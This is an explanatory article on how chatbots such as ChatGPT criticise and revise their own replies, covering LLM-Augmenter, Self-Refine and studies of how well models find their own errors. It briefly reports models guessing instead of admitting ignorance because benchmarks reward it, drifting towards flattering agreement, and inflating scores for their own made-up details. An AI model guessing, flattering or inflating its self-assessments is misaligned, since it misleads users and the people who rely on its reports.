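# ChatGPT as a critic of its own dialogue replies: how self-criticism works and how reliable it is

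## What it means for a chatbot to criticise its own reply

A program built around a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can ask the model to find faults in its first answer and then to write a better version that addresses them. The user sees only the final version. Researchers call the fault-finding step self-criticism. For factual questions, this step is meant to catch false statements before the user reads them, but whether it does depends heavily on what else is in the model's input.

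A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the possible continuations of the text it receives, called the prompt. It writes by picking likely continuations, a piece at a time. In a chatbot, the surrounding program adds standing instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes evidence to the user's latest message. Evidence here means text that a search has retrieved from outside the model. A draft reply is a candidate response that the model has written but the surrounding program has not yet sent.

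### Why a first draft can be fluent and false

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. When they asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave a believable title and a year, both wrong.

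A model can write fluently and still get facts wrong because it can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar from enough text, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Having learned a thousand birthdays does not help it predict the next one. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after that training.

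Their argument runs through a second task, which is judging. Split all the plausible statements of some kind into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and let err be the share of the model's output that lands in E. Now use the same model as a judge. Show it a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain threshold probability. If err_judge is the share of these verdicts that are wrong, then

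err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where there are 364 incorrect dates for each correct one. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps it small. When both terms are small, a model that often misjudges whether answers are correct will also often write incorrect ones.

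The bound runs only in that direction. A model might judge well and still write badly, and that gap is the room in which self-criticism could work. For an obscure birthday there is probably no such room. With no pattern to go on, a writer who has to name the date will hit it about once in 365 tries, and a judge who has to sort the half-and-half mixture into right and wrong dates does about as well as a coin. (The theorem concerns a raw model's probabilities, so for a chatbot that writes criticism in sentences it is a guide and not a proof.)

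Even after developers train a raw model further to turn it into an assistant, it may still guess instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that this training also pushes models towards agreement, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models' confidence tracks their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. A model could use that confidence when criticising its own replies.

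Some causes are more mundane. Peng, Galley and colleagues (2023), in *Check Your Facts and Try Again*, point out that a model stores its training text imperfectly, that the world changes after training ends, and that private databases were never in the training text. Newer models still hallucinate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a 4.2% rate for an unreleased Google model on a benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

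### The loop in five steps

The table shows the whole procedure. M is the model, p₁ to p₅ are written instructions, q is the user's message and the conversation before it, and e is the evidence, if any.

| Step | In symbols | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | d = M(p₁, q, e) | a candidate reply |
| 2. Score | u = M(p₂, q, e, d) | a number for how well the draft meets a stated aim |
| 3. Criticism | f = M(p₃, q, e, d) | text that names the draft's faults |
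| 4. Revision | r = M(p₄, q, e, d, f) | a new candidate reply |
| 5. Accept or repeat | g = M(p₅, q, e, r) | "send", or "repeat" with r as the new d |

The number u is the utility score. The stated aim might be politeness, or staying close to the evidence. The rule g is the gate, which decides whether a draft is sent as it is or revised. A designer can also put the gate straight after the score, so that a good first draft skips steps 3 and 4. The score and the criticism have different uses. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* that a number is easy for a program to act on but carries little detail about what to fix, while a sentence can name the fault and suggest a repair.

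*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that covers most of the loop. The input is a story about a quiet king, and its last words reveal that he is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarise the setting, and the draft describes a medieval kingdom. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the draft has flaws, so lower is better. The criticism is that the answer should mention a video game. The revision reads "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft". In their refinement experiments, Saunders and colleagues used the same flaw score as a gate to choose between the original and the revision.

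They had fine-tuned their model for these jobs by training it further on human-written examples of each. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with no extra training, which drafts, criticises and revises in response to separate prompts. The criticism prompt can also include a request for a score or a signal to stop, so all five steps can be requests to one unchanged model. A designer can also divide the steps between systems. Pan and colleagues compare the parties to a patient, a doctor and a treatment, and the doctor may well be another model or an ordinary program. The term self-criticism applies only when f comes from the model that wrote d.

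Criticising a reply does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so the next conversation starts from the same place. The critic also has the same store of facts as the writer, since both are the same model given different instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one at the start. Saunders and colleagues had already offered an explanation, which is that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, just as checking a filled-in puzzle takes less work than solving one. Much of the disagreement about self-criticism is over how far this holds for factual statements, and the birthday example suggests that for some it does not hold at all.

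### Supported by the evidence, or true

A critic can judge a draft by two standards. Groundedness is how well the supplied evidence supports the reply, and factuality is how accurately the reply describes the world. *FactCG* (2025) gives a useful test for groundedness, which is whether an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. If the document is wrong, a reply can be grounded in it without being factual.

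> Evidence: The 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars.
>
> Draft reply: Mars hosted the Summer Olympics in 2024.

This reply is fully grounded but false. The false document comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for the reverse case, in which a model reads about Mars and answers "Paris", which is true but ungrounded. Bang and colleagues stress that checking factuality requires a reference outside the model. The critic can check groundedness using only the prompt.

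Authors do not consistently distinguish factuality from groundedness. Some call an ungrounded statement a hallucination even when it is true. Peng and colleagues give a "factuality score" as an example of what can drive their system's feedback, but the score in their dialogue experiments measures groundedness by counting the words that the reply shares with the evidence.

Chat assistants do sometimes retrieve bad evidence in practice. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants with web search on 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles. About one conversation in seven with GPT-4o or GPT-5 included a disinformation source. Only around 2% of the rated sources these two cited had low credibility, and an assistant may cite a bad site to rebut it, so the one-in-seven figure doesn't measure how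 many replies were false. But a critic that checks only whether a reply matches its sources would sometimes be checking it against disinformation.

The two standards also require different abilities. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models separately on staying grounded in a given document and on answering factual questions from memory. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on grounding (69.0% and 69.9%) but very differently on questions from memory (76.4% and 30.7%).

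### What the model receives between draft and revision

Huang and colleagues named the simplest version of the loop intrinsic self-correction. In this version, the model revises its first answer without any new outside information, such as a search result, an error message from running code, or a hint that the answer was wrong.

Results do not carry over between revising alone and revising with outside feedback. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on reasoning problems, models generally got worse when they revised alone and better when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found that revision worked well with reliable outside feedback, but that no study had shown it working on general tasks with feedback from a model that had only been prompted.

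Results from newer models are less negative. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found gains across their benchmarks. The largest were on logic puzzles whose answers a model can check clause by clause, where a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors. However, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback cannot identify the missing information.

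Often the evidence is already in the prompt when the model writes its first draft. If the model then criticises that draft, this counts as intrinsic self-correction under the definition above, because no new information arrives. The definition fits awkwardly, though, because the model can check the draft against a text instead of relying on memory. If the program searches only after the draft, the improvement may come from the search, which could have helped the first draft just as much. Kamoi and colleagues call comparisons between such drafts and their revisions unfair when a study uses them to show that models can correct their own best answers.

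### Where the procedure came from

The critique-and-revise loop took shape in 2022. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to help people grade model outputs, found that graders spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw the model's criticisms. Larger models could also use their own criticisms to improve their own summaries. In December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Constitutional AI*. They prompted a model to list the ways in which its last response was harmful and then rewrite it, and repeated this step four times, drawing the wording of the prompts at random from 16 principles. They aimed to make responses less harmful, not more accurate, and used the revisions to train a new model instead of sending them to a user. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally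 less harmful, and with large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. In early 2023, researchers applied the loop to improving replies at the time of use. Peng and colleagues at Microsoft built LLM-Augmenter around ChatGPT and published it in February, and Self-Refine followed in March.

"ChatGPT" in those 2023 studies means a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Madaan and colleagues specify gpt-3.5-turbo. The product now runs on GPT-6, according to the French news report *Même avec un abonnement payant, ChatGPT peut encore vous raconter n'importe quoi* (24matins, 2026), so the 2023 scores don't measure the current chatbot. Weaknesses of this kind can fade quickly. Губайловский's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which nearly half of the documented weaknesses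 of language models disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper to describe them. According to the same article, the newest models almost never invent references, but 24matins lists invented sources among the faults that ChatGPT still has.

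## LLM-Augmenter: how ChatGPT was made to check and revise its replies

LLM-Augmenter is a program that sits between the user and ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues designed it for models they could query but not retrain, so it improves replies only by changing the prompt. It first searches for evidence, then runs a loop of drafting, scoring and revising.

### A question about beer

In one of the paper's examples, a user talking to a travel assistant wants a moderately priced restaurant in the north of town and has turned down Golden Wok. The assistant offers The Nirala, which serves Indian food, and the user asks whether the beer there is good value for money.

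ChatGPT had only the conversation to work from, so it apologised, said it had no information on The Nirala's beer prices and suggested contacting the restaurant. The reply was honest but not very helpful, because a database of reviews had some information about those prices.

LLM-Augmenter keeps everything it needs for the current question in a module called Working Memory, which has six entries. This is roughly what they hold just after ChatGPT's first draft has failed the check:

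| Entry | Symbol | Contents in the Nirala case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | q | whether the beer is good value |
| Evidence | e | four passages from reviews and one entry from a list of frequently asked questions |
| Drafts | o | the first draft |
| Utility score | u | a number below the threshold |
| Feedback | f | a fixed message asking for another attempt |
| History | h | the conversation up to the question |

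The evidence comes from the Knowledge Consolidator, which has three parts in the full design. A retriever turns the question and the history into search queries and runs them on the web or a private database. An entity linker attaches a Wikipedia description to each name in the results, and a chainer removes irrelevant material and joins the rest into short chains. For customer service, Peng and colleagues describe only a retriever. It returns the top five snippets using BM25, an old formula that takes little compute and ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

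One reviewer of The Nirala thought the drinks were well priced, and another disliked their prices. A third mentioned "a modest drinks menu with some affordable prices", and a fourth found "them" overpriced and mediocre. According to the remaining snippet, the restaurant serves alcohol, but there is nothing about beer in any of the five.

The Prompt Engine then builds a single prompt from the conversation, the evidence, and an instruction to act as a travel-planning chatbot and answer nicely. ChatGPT's first draft ignored the evidence. It wrote "I do not have information on the value of their beer" and added that it knew only the restaurant's location and price range. Perhaps the missing word "beer" caused the failure, but Peng and colleagues attribute it to the general unpredictability of the model's output.

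Next, the Utility module compared the draft with the evidence and gave it a score below the threshold. That triggered the template feedback: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." The program uses the same two sentences for every draft that fails. They don't quite fit this draft, which left out the reviews without contradicting them, and they don't specify what a better answer would contain.

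The Prompt Engine added the message to the prompt and queried ChatGPT again. This time ChatGPT wrote that some reviewers described the drinks as "priced well" while others found the prices "to be overpriced and mediocre". The new draft passed, and the program sent it to the user. The human reply in the dataset also describes the reviewers as split about half and half.

The second draft is clearly the better answer, though it follows the reviews a little loosely. It doesn't mention that they are about drinks in general, not beer, and it takes "them" in the fourth review to mean the prices. *What do others think?* (Zhao, Gella and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, treats each sentence of a review as a separate snippet, so a snippet can contain a pronoun without the noun it refers to.

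The design also allows more specific feedback. In a second example, about football transfers, the message is that there is no information on the number of international titles. A separate text-writing model can write such messages, or ChatGPT can write them itself, which makes them self-criticism. Peng and colleagues also tried this in a smaller comparison of feedback types, but the customer-service results below use the template.

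### How the program picks its next step

A module called the Policy chooses whether to fetch evidence, ask ChatGPT for a draft, or send the draft to the user. Peng and colleagues describe the conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The state s is the contents of Working Memory, and each action a earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to a new state with some probability. The best policy has the highest expected reward.

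In the ChatGPT experiments, the system followed a fixed policy of always retrieving evidence, evaluating the draft and giving feedback for the revision. The policy was written by hand because learning one by trial and error takes many queries, and access to ChatGPT was limited at the time.

The paper leaves part of this rule unclear. Peng and colleagues write that ChatGPT evaluates the draft, but in the Nirala example the system compares a word-overlap score with a threshold. They never give the threshold, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to guess it. Depending on the value chosen, nearly every first draft could pass or nearly every one could be sent back.

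They did train a policy using T5-Base, a small language model they could query freely, with the word-overlap score as its reward. The policy overtook random choices after 600 conversations and levelled off at a score of about 37.5, almost the same as the hand-written rule's.

In another experiment, ChatGPT decided whether it needed a search, and it asked for one in 24% of cases. This scored higher than never searching but lower than always searching, so ChatGPT apparently missed some cases where a search would have helped.

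Querying ChatGPT a second time to revise a reply makes the user wait longer, which Peng and colleagues name as a main limitation. They suggest showing the first draft immediately, then offering the improved version to users willing to wait.

### Knowledge F1

The score in the Utility module is Knowledge F1, or KF1. It counts the words that a reply shares with the evidence and combines two fractions:

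precision = shared words / words in the reply

recall = shared words / words in the evidence

KF1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the only evidence is one of the Nirala reviews, "The drinks are priced well", and the reply is "The drinks are good value", each has five words and they share three. Precision and recall are both 3/5, so KF1 is 0.60. Papers usually multiply this by 100 and report it as 60.

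The reply "The drinks are not priced well" has six words, five of which are in the evidence. Precision is 5/6, recall is 1, and KF1 is about 0.91. Without "not", the score would be 1. The reply that contradicts the review scores far higher than the one that paraphrases it, because KF1 ignores what the words mean together.

The exact score depends on how the program counts words. A scoring script hosted on Hugging Face first removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", which lowers the contradiction's score slightly to 0.89. *Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems* (Lian, Xie and colleagues, 2019), which Peng and colleagues also cite, uses an earlier version of the measure that leaves out all stopwords, very common words such as "are". Many stopword lists include "not". With such a list, the contradiction and the review both reduce to "drinks", "priced"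 and "well", so the contradiction gets a perfect 1.

In the Nirala case, KF1 correctly ranks the second draft above the first. The five evidence snippets contain 72 words in total. The first draft has 27 words and shares 10 of them with the evidence, mostly words like "I" and "the", for a KF1 of about 0.20. The second draft has 25 words and shares 19, for about 0.39. These are plain word counts, with a misspelt "are" in the evidence corrected. So the check catches a draft that ignores the evidence, but it would probably miss one that used the reviewers' words to state the opposite of what they wrote.

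Long evidence also gives long replies an advantage. Suppose a reply has L words, the evidence has E words, and a share p of the reply's words appear in the evidence. Then

KF1 = 2pL / (L + E)

and the score rises with L even when p stays the same. A 25-word reply made up entirely of words from the Nirala evidence could reach only 0.52.

A high KF1 score also doesn't show that a reply is natural. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), which Peng and colleagues cite for KF1 as a utility score, reports KF1 for replies written by people. These replies scored 35.9 in conversations based on Wikipedia articles and 5.21 in conversations about films, while copying the evidence word for word scores 100 in both. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable, and above some level a higher KF1 may only mean more copying.

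Other researchers have added two measures to address these weaknesses, though neither would catch the stray "not". Shuster and colleagues added a score that counts only words that are infrequent in the dataset, so common words such as "the" don't raise a reply's score. *KCTS* (2023) reports KF1 alongside a separate measure of copying, calculated as 1 − LD/max(|y|, |k|), where LD is the number of single edits needed to turn the reply y into the evidence k. A value near 1 means the reply is little more than a copy of the evidence.

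LLM-Augmenter uses KF1 in two ways, and the evidence can differ between them. During the conversation, KF1 is used to check the draft against whatever the retriever found. Afterwards, it is used to score the final reply against the passages that a human writer used when composing the dataset's own reply. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that only datasets with such labelled passages allow this second use. If the retriever finds the wrong passages, a draft can pass the check and still score poorly.

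### The test conversations

The customer-service conversations are about hotels and restaurants and come from a public competition, DSTC11 Track 5. Zhao and colleagues took existing dialogues and had crowd workers insert a question that calls for an opinion, such as whether the wifi is reliable. They also asked the workers to write a reply that reflects the range and proportion of views in the relevant reviews. By that standard, the second Nirala draft is only partly right, because it gives both sides but not how many reviewers took each.

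Peng and colleagues call the source material Yelp reviews, but according to Zhao and colleagues, crowd workers wrote the reviews too, from an assigned persona and a list of points to praise or criticise. Each of the 33 hotels and 110 restaurants has ten reviews, which are shorter than real ones. The competition's test set was not yet available, so Peng and colleagues used the validation set, which has 2,129 conversations according to Zhao and colleagues.

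For the other dialogue task, News Chat, the researchers collected Reddit threads from 2021 and 2022 that link to news articles. They picked the passage that best matched each conversation by word overlap and dropped examples with low overlap, which left 1,370 examples. This selection probably favours conversations where a word-overlap score like KF1 works well.

### What evidence and feedback each added

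The table gives the main results. "Ideal evidence" means the program skipped the search and gave ChatGPT the passages labelled as correct. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human reply, and BLEURT is a trained model's estimate of how similar the two replies are.

| Task and set-up | KF1 | BLEU | BLEURT | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer service** | | | | |
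| ChatGPT alone | 31.33 | 4.70 | 47.99 | 28.81 |
| Retrieved evidence | 34.07 | 4.78 | 47.21 | 32.65 |
| Retrieved evidence and feedback | 37.41 | 3.86 | 44.71 | 45.07 |
| Ideal evidence | 45.63 | 6.54 | 54.38 | 33.04 |
| Ideal evidence and feedback | 52.83 | 5.63 | 52.49 | 45.09 |
| **News Chat** | | | | |
| ChatGPT alone | 26.71 | 1.01 | 26.98 | 58.94 |
| Retrieved evidence | 34.96 | 6.71 | 26.89 | 46.74 |
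| Retrieved evidence and feedback | 36.41 | 7.63 | 27.71 | 54.24 |
| Ideal evidence | 57.44 | 19.24 | 40.55 | 44.35 |
| Ideal evidence and feedback | 60.76 | 21.49 | 42.15 | 47.19 |

Feedback raised KF1 by 1.5 to 7.2 points in all four comparisons. In customer service with retrieved evidence, it added 3.3 points, slightly more than the 2.7 that retrieval itself had added. But ChatGPT scored 31.33 there without any evidence, so a large part of every customer service score comes from words that any reply on the subject would contain.

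The quality of the evidence mattered more than the feedback. Customer-service replies scored 8 points higher with ideal evidence and no feedback than with retrieved evidence and feedback, and in News Chat the gap was 21 points. BM25 is weak at finding opinions. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on their dataset, only about a third of the sentences it selected were relevant, and it found only about a third of the relevant ones. The best ranking model they trained for the task found 86% of them. Revision cannot add a review that the search missed, which is one reason later systems put more work into retrieval.

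In customer service, feedback also made the replies much longer. When ChatGPT had retrieved evidence, feedback raised the average length from 32.65 to 45.07 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 24 for human replies in the dataset. BLEU and BLEURT both fell, so by those two measures the revised replies were less like what a person would write. In News Chat, the replies also grew, but they stayed shorter than ChatGPT's unaided ones, and BLEU and BLEURT rose.

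A rough estimate from the KF1 formula suggests that longer replies could account for all of the customer-service gain. In the validation set, a question has about four relevant sentences of about 15 words each, so E is around 63. With ideal evidence, feedback raised the average reply length from 33 to 45 words. If the share of words that come from the evidence had stayed the same, the extra length would have raised KF1 by about 21%. KF1 actually rose by 16%, which implies that the share fell from about 66% to 63%. An estimate from averages can't show what happened in individual replies, and a longer reply may be better if it covers both sides of a disagreement. Still, the figures are consistent with ChatGPT responding to the feedback by writing more, with about the same mix of words as before.

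A second reason for caution is that the check that triggers a revision and the final evaluation use the same kind of score. A draft with a low KF1 gets another try, so the average would rise somewhat even if the feedback message had no effect. As a control, Peng and colleagues queried ChatGPT twice without any feedback and kept the draft with the higher utility score. KF1 rose only slightly, much less than it did with the check and the message together. So the message does seem to change what ChatGPT writes, even if the change is mostly towards using more of the evidence.

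Peng and colleagues also graded replies against correct answers instead of evidence. They used questions from OTT-QA, a dataset in which answering often requires combining a Wikipedia table with a separate passage. ChatGPT alone got an F1 of 0.59 out of 100. It declined to answer 17% of the questions, and most of its errors were invented answers. Evidence from the full retriever, linker and chainer raised F1 to 8.08, and adding template feedback raised it to 11.80.

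Most of that last gain was in recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, which rose from 14.77 to 33.87. Precision rose only from 7.06 to 8.93. ChatGPT included the right words more often, but still surrounded them with many others where the test expected a short answer. This result is the paper's most direct support for the idea that feedback can make replies more factual as well as more grounded. However, the feedback came from the template, and the evidence contained the answer only about half the time.

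### What human judges preferred

Peng and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare replies from LLM-Augmenter and ChatGPT alone for 948 customer-service examples. The workers judged LLM-Augmenter's reply more useful in 45.07% of cases and ChatGPT's in 34.07%, with about 21% tied. They judged LLM-Augmenter more human-sounding in 35.22% of cases and ChatGPT in 30.92%. The paper reports relative gains of 32.3% for usefulness and 12.9% for sounding human, although the second figure works out at 13.9% from the paper's table.

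Both differences are statistically significant, but the workers agreed little with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, was 0.15 for usefulness and 0.07 for humanness. With so many examples, an average preference can be real even when individual judgments are close to random.

Peng and colleagues treat usefulness as a measure of groundedness and hallucination, but they asked the workers which response "sounds more useful", and a reply can sound useful while misreporting the reviews. In the paper's abstract, they write that LLM-Augmenter reduces ChatGPT's hallucinations. Their summary on Microsoft's website describes the overall result more carefully, as an improvement in ChatGPT's "groundedness in external knowledge", which is closer to what KF1 measures.

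According to the paper's limitations section, the current version "does not include human evaluation", but one will be added. This passage is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the human evaluation results appear a few pages before it. The workers compared plain ChatGPT with the complete system, which had both retrieved reviews and feedback. They never saw a version with reviews but no feedback, so their preference for the complete system may be due entirely to the reviews.

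## How a model writes criticism of its own reply

LLM-Augmenter uses the same template message for every failed draft, so ChatGPT has to determine what to change. In Self-Refine, the model writes a new criticism of each draft.

### The algorithm line by line

In the letters of the earlier five-step table, the algorithm that Madaan and colleagues published looks like this:

1. d₀ = M(p₁, q)
2. For t = 0, 1, 2, …, repeat lines 3 to 5
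3. fₜ = M(p₃, q, dₜ)
4. If stop(fₜ, t) is true, send dₜ and finish
5. dₜ₊₁ = M(p₄, q, d₀, f₀, …, dₜ, fₜ)

Line 1 produces the first draft. All three prompts contain examples for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting. Each example in the drafting prompt p₁ has an input and an output. The examples in the criticism prompt p₃ also include a criticism of the output, and those in the revision prompt p₄ include both a criticism and an improved version. For dialogue, the researchers wrote the example criticisms and improvements themselves.

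In line 3, the critic receives the user's message and the latest draft. Line 4 ends the loop after a set number of rounds (at most four, or three for dialogue) or when the criticism contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Line 5 gives the reviser every earlier draft and criticism to help it avoid repeating mistakes. The critic doesn't get this history, so it could ask for a change in one round and the opposite change in the next. The loop also doesn't include any retrieved evidence.

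Madaan and colleagues want the criticism to be "specific", meaning that it identifies concrete phrases to change, and "actionable", meaning that it contains a concrete action likely to improve the output. In one of their examples, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n with a loop. The criticism is specific because it identifies the loop as the reason the program is slow, and actionable because it includes the formula n(n+1)/2 as a replacement. Generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", is neither, and it helped less in their tests.

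### Ten scores for a reply about table tennis

For dialogue, the critic scores each draft from 1 to 3 on ten qualities, for a total of 10 to 30. In one worked example, a user discussing hobbies mentions an interest in playing table tennis, and the draft reply is friendly but says nothing substantive.

The chatbot writes that the game sounds fun, that it is "not very good at table tennis" and that playing must be a good way to meet people and keep fit. The example gives this draft the following scores:

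| Quality | Score |
|---|---|
| Relevant | 3 |
| Informative | 1 |
| Interesting | 1 |
| Consistent | 3 |
| Helpful | 1 |
| Engaging | 2 |
| Specific | 1 |
| Safe | 3 |
| User understanding | 2 |
| Fluent | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** |

The model writes a short comment with each score. Its comment for "informative" is that the reply has no information about table tennis or how to play it. The improved reply asks whether the user has tried the game and suggests beginner tutorials on YouTube. It's a better reply, but none of the ten comments recommends an action or identifies a phrase to change, so the example doesn't meet the researchers' own definition of good criticism.

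None of the ten qualities covers whether the reply is true. "Informative" requires relevant information, "consistent" is about tone and topic, and "safe" covers offensive or harmful content, sensitive topics and personal information. The draft's remark about not being very good at table tennis has no basis in the conversation, and a chatbot can't play the game, but the criticism doesn't mention this. In another worked example, a chatbot that claims to run on kebabs adds that they give it "the perfect combination of nutrients and energy", and that reply gets 3 out of 3 for being informative. A model that imitates these examples could easily learn that made-up details earn points.

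The kebab example also contains mistakes. The user asks why kebabs are special, and the first draft is "That's just the way it is." This draft scores 2 out of 3 for explaining how the robot's machinery breaks down meat, but that explanation came from an earlier turn. The scores for the improved version add up to 29, but the stated total is 30.

In dialogue, the system sends the revision with the highest total score, which may not be the last one, because scores don't always rise from one revision to the next. When the model was looking for a good acronym, its totals over four rounds were 11, 17, 12 and 17. The system chooses only among revisions, so the user gets one even when the first draft scored best. The choice also relies on the model's scores for its own replies, which may be inflated.

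### Whether the revised replies were better

Madaan and colleagues compared revisions with first drafts from three OpenAI models, using both an automatic judge and people. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Automatic judge: revision | Automatic judge: first draft | People: revision | People: first draft | People: equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6 | 36.4 | 36 | 23 | 41 |
| ChatGPT | 59.9 | 40.1 | 48 | 18 | 50 |
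| GPT-4 | 74.6 | 25.4 | 54 | 16 | 30 |

In the automatic comparison, ChatGPT's revisions scored 59.9 against 40.1 for its first drafts, a statistically significant difference. The main text gives the judge as GPT-4, but the appendix on dialogue gives it as text-davinci-003, which the table lists as GPT-3.5. Human judges compared 100 pairs of replies for each model, with the ten qualities in front of them. Their figures for ChatGPT add up to 116, so at least one is wrong. The result was similar in a separate blind test of 150 examples judged by the researchers, who preferred the revision in 47.58% of cases and the first draft in 19.66%, and rated the rest as ties.

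Both kinds of judge preferred the revisions, but errors in the prompt may have weakened the first drafts. The published drafting prompt lists the traits a reply should have, but it describes an interesting reply as one that "is not interesting" and an engaging one as "not very engaging". If the experiments used this wording, some of the gain may come from undoing a bad instruction. The researchers judged the revisions to be more engaging, more interesting and generally more elaborate.

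One experiment gives good evidence that criticism and revision do more than give the model extra attempts, at least for the qualities its human judges considered. Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four outputs without any criticism and asked people to compare them with the revised one. People preferred the revised output to all four.

### How often the criticism is wrong

Madaan and colleagues also checked a sample of the dialogue criticisms by hand and found that 25% were incorrect, 30% were generic and 10% had the wrong score. In one example of a wrong score, the comment is that a supportive message "is informative to the user", which confuses comfort with information. They don't give the sample size or make clear whether the percentages refer to all criticisms or only to the unhelpful ones.

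Among 35 code and mathematics cases in which a loop of criticism and revision had failed to improve the output, the criticism put the error in the wrong place in 33% and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser failed to carry out good advice in only 6%.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, developed a way to score criticism called MetaCritique. GPT-4 splits a criticism into its smallest separate claims and checks each one. It also writes a reference criticism, a thorough one to compare against. Precision and recall then count claims instead of words:

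precision = true claims / all claims in the criticism

recall = reference claims that the criticism covers / all reference claims

F1 combines the two with the same formula as KF1.

In their main example, Kevin is more versatile physically than Nick because one of the two is an injured athlete in bed. A model has to decide which one is injured, and it wrongly chooses Kevin. The criticism begins by calling this answer correct and then asks for a clearer justification. Five of its seven claims count as true, and it covers two of the five reference claims. Precision is 5/7, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 20/39, or about 0.51. (The paper's figure gives 10/39, which leaves out the factor of 2.)

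This criticism gets the most important point backwards, but its precision is still 71% because precision counts every claim equally. A reviser who trusted it would keep the wrong answer and explain it more clearly.

GPT-3.5's criticisms had an average precision of 80.79% and recall of 64.27%, compared with 83.19% and 60.65% for human criticisms. Judged by precision, about a fifth of GPT-3.5's claims were false. The answers came from an existing dataset and all contained flaws, so the figures don't show how often a model would find fault with a good answer or how well it would criticise its own.

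The scores seem to reflect how useful a criticism is for revising an answer. When GPT-4 revised the same answer twice, using a different criticism each time, human judges preferred the revision based on the higher-scoring criticism in 51% of cases and the other in 27%. But Sun and colleagues warn that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where many different suggestions could be good. This probably applies to small talk about table tennis too.

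### Why finding an error is harder than fixing it

Self-Refine barely improved ChatGPT's results in school mathematics, from 74.8% of problems solved at first to 75.0% after revision. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's feedback, which was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. About 25% of its solutions were wrong, but at most 6% of all solutions received any other feedback. Even if all of that feedback was about wrong solutions, ChatGPT caught fewer than a quarter of its errors.

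The criticism prompt contains the statement "There is an error in the code above", followed by instructions to find the error, check each part and see "if everything looks good". The worked example also marks correct lines with "looks good", so ChatGPT may have copied the phrase without doing the check. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revision, ChatGPT's score rose to 76.2% and GPT-3.5's from 64.1% to 68.9%.

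Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one alphabetical sorting puzzle, for example, the word "hypochlorite" drops out of the list at the fourth step. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, the markers had no special training, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the exact step, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.87% of cases with its best prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 10% and 15%.

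Next, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, so the "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

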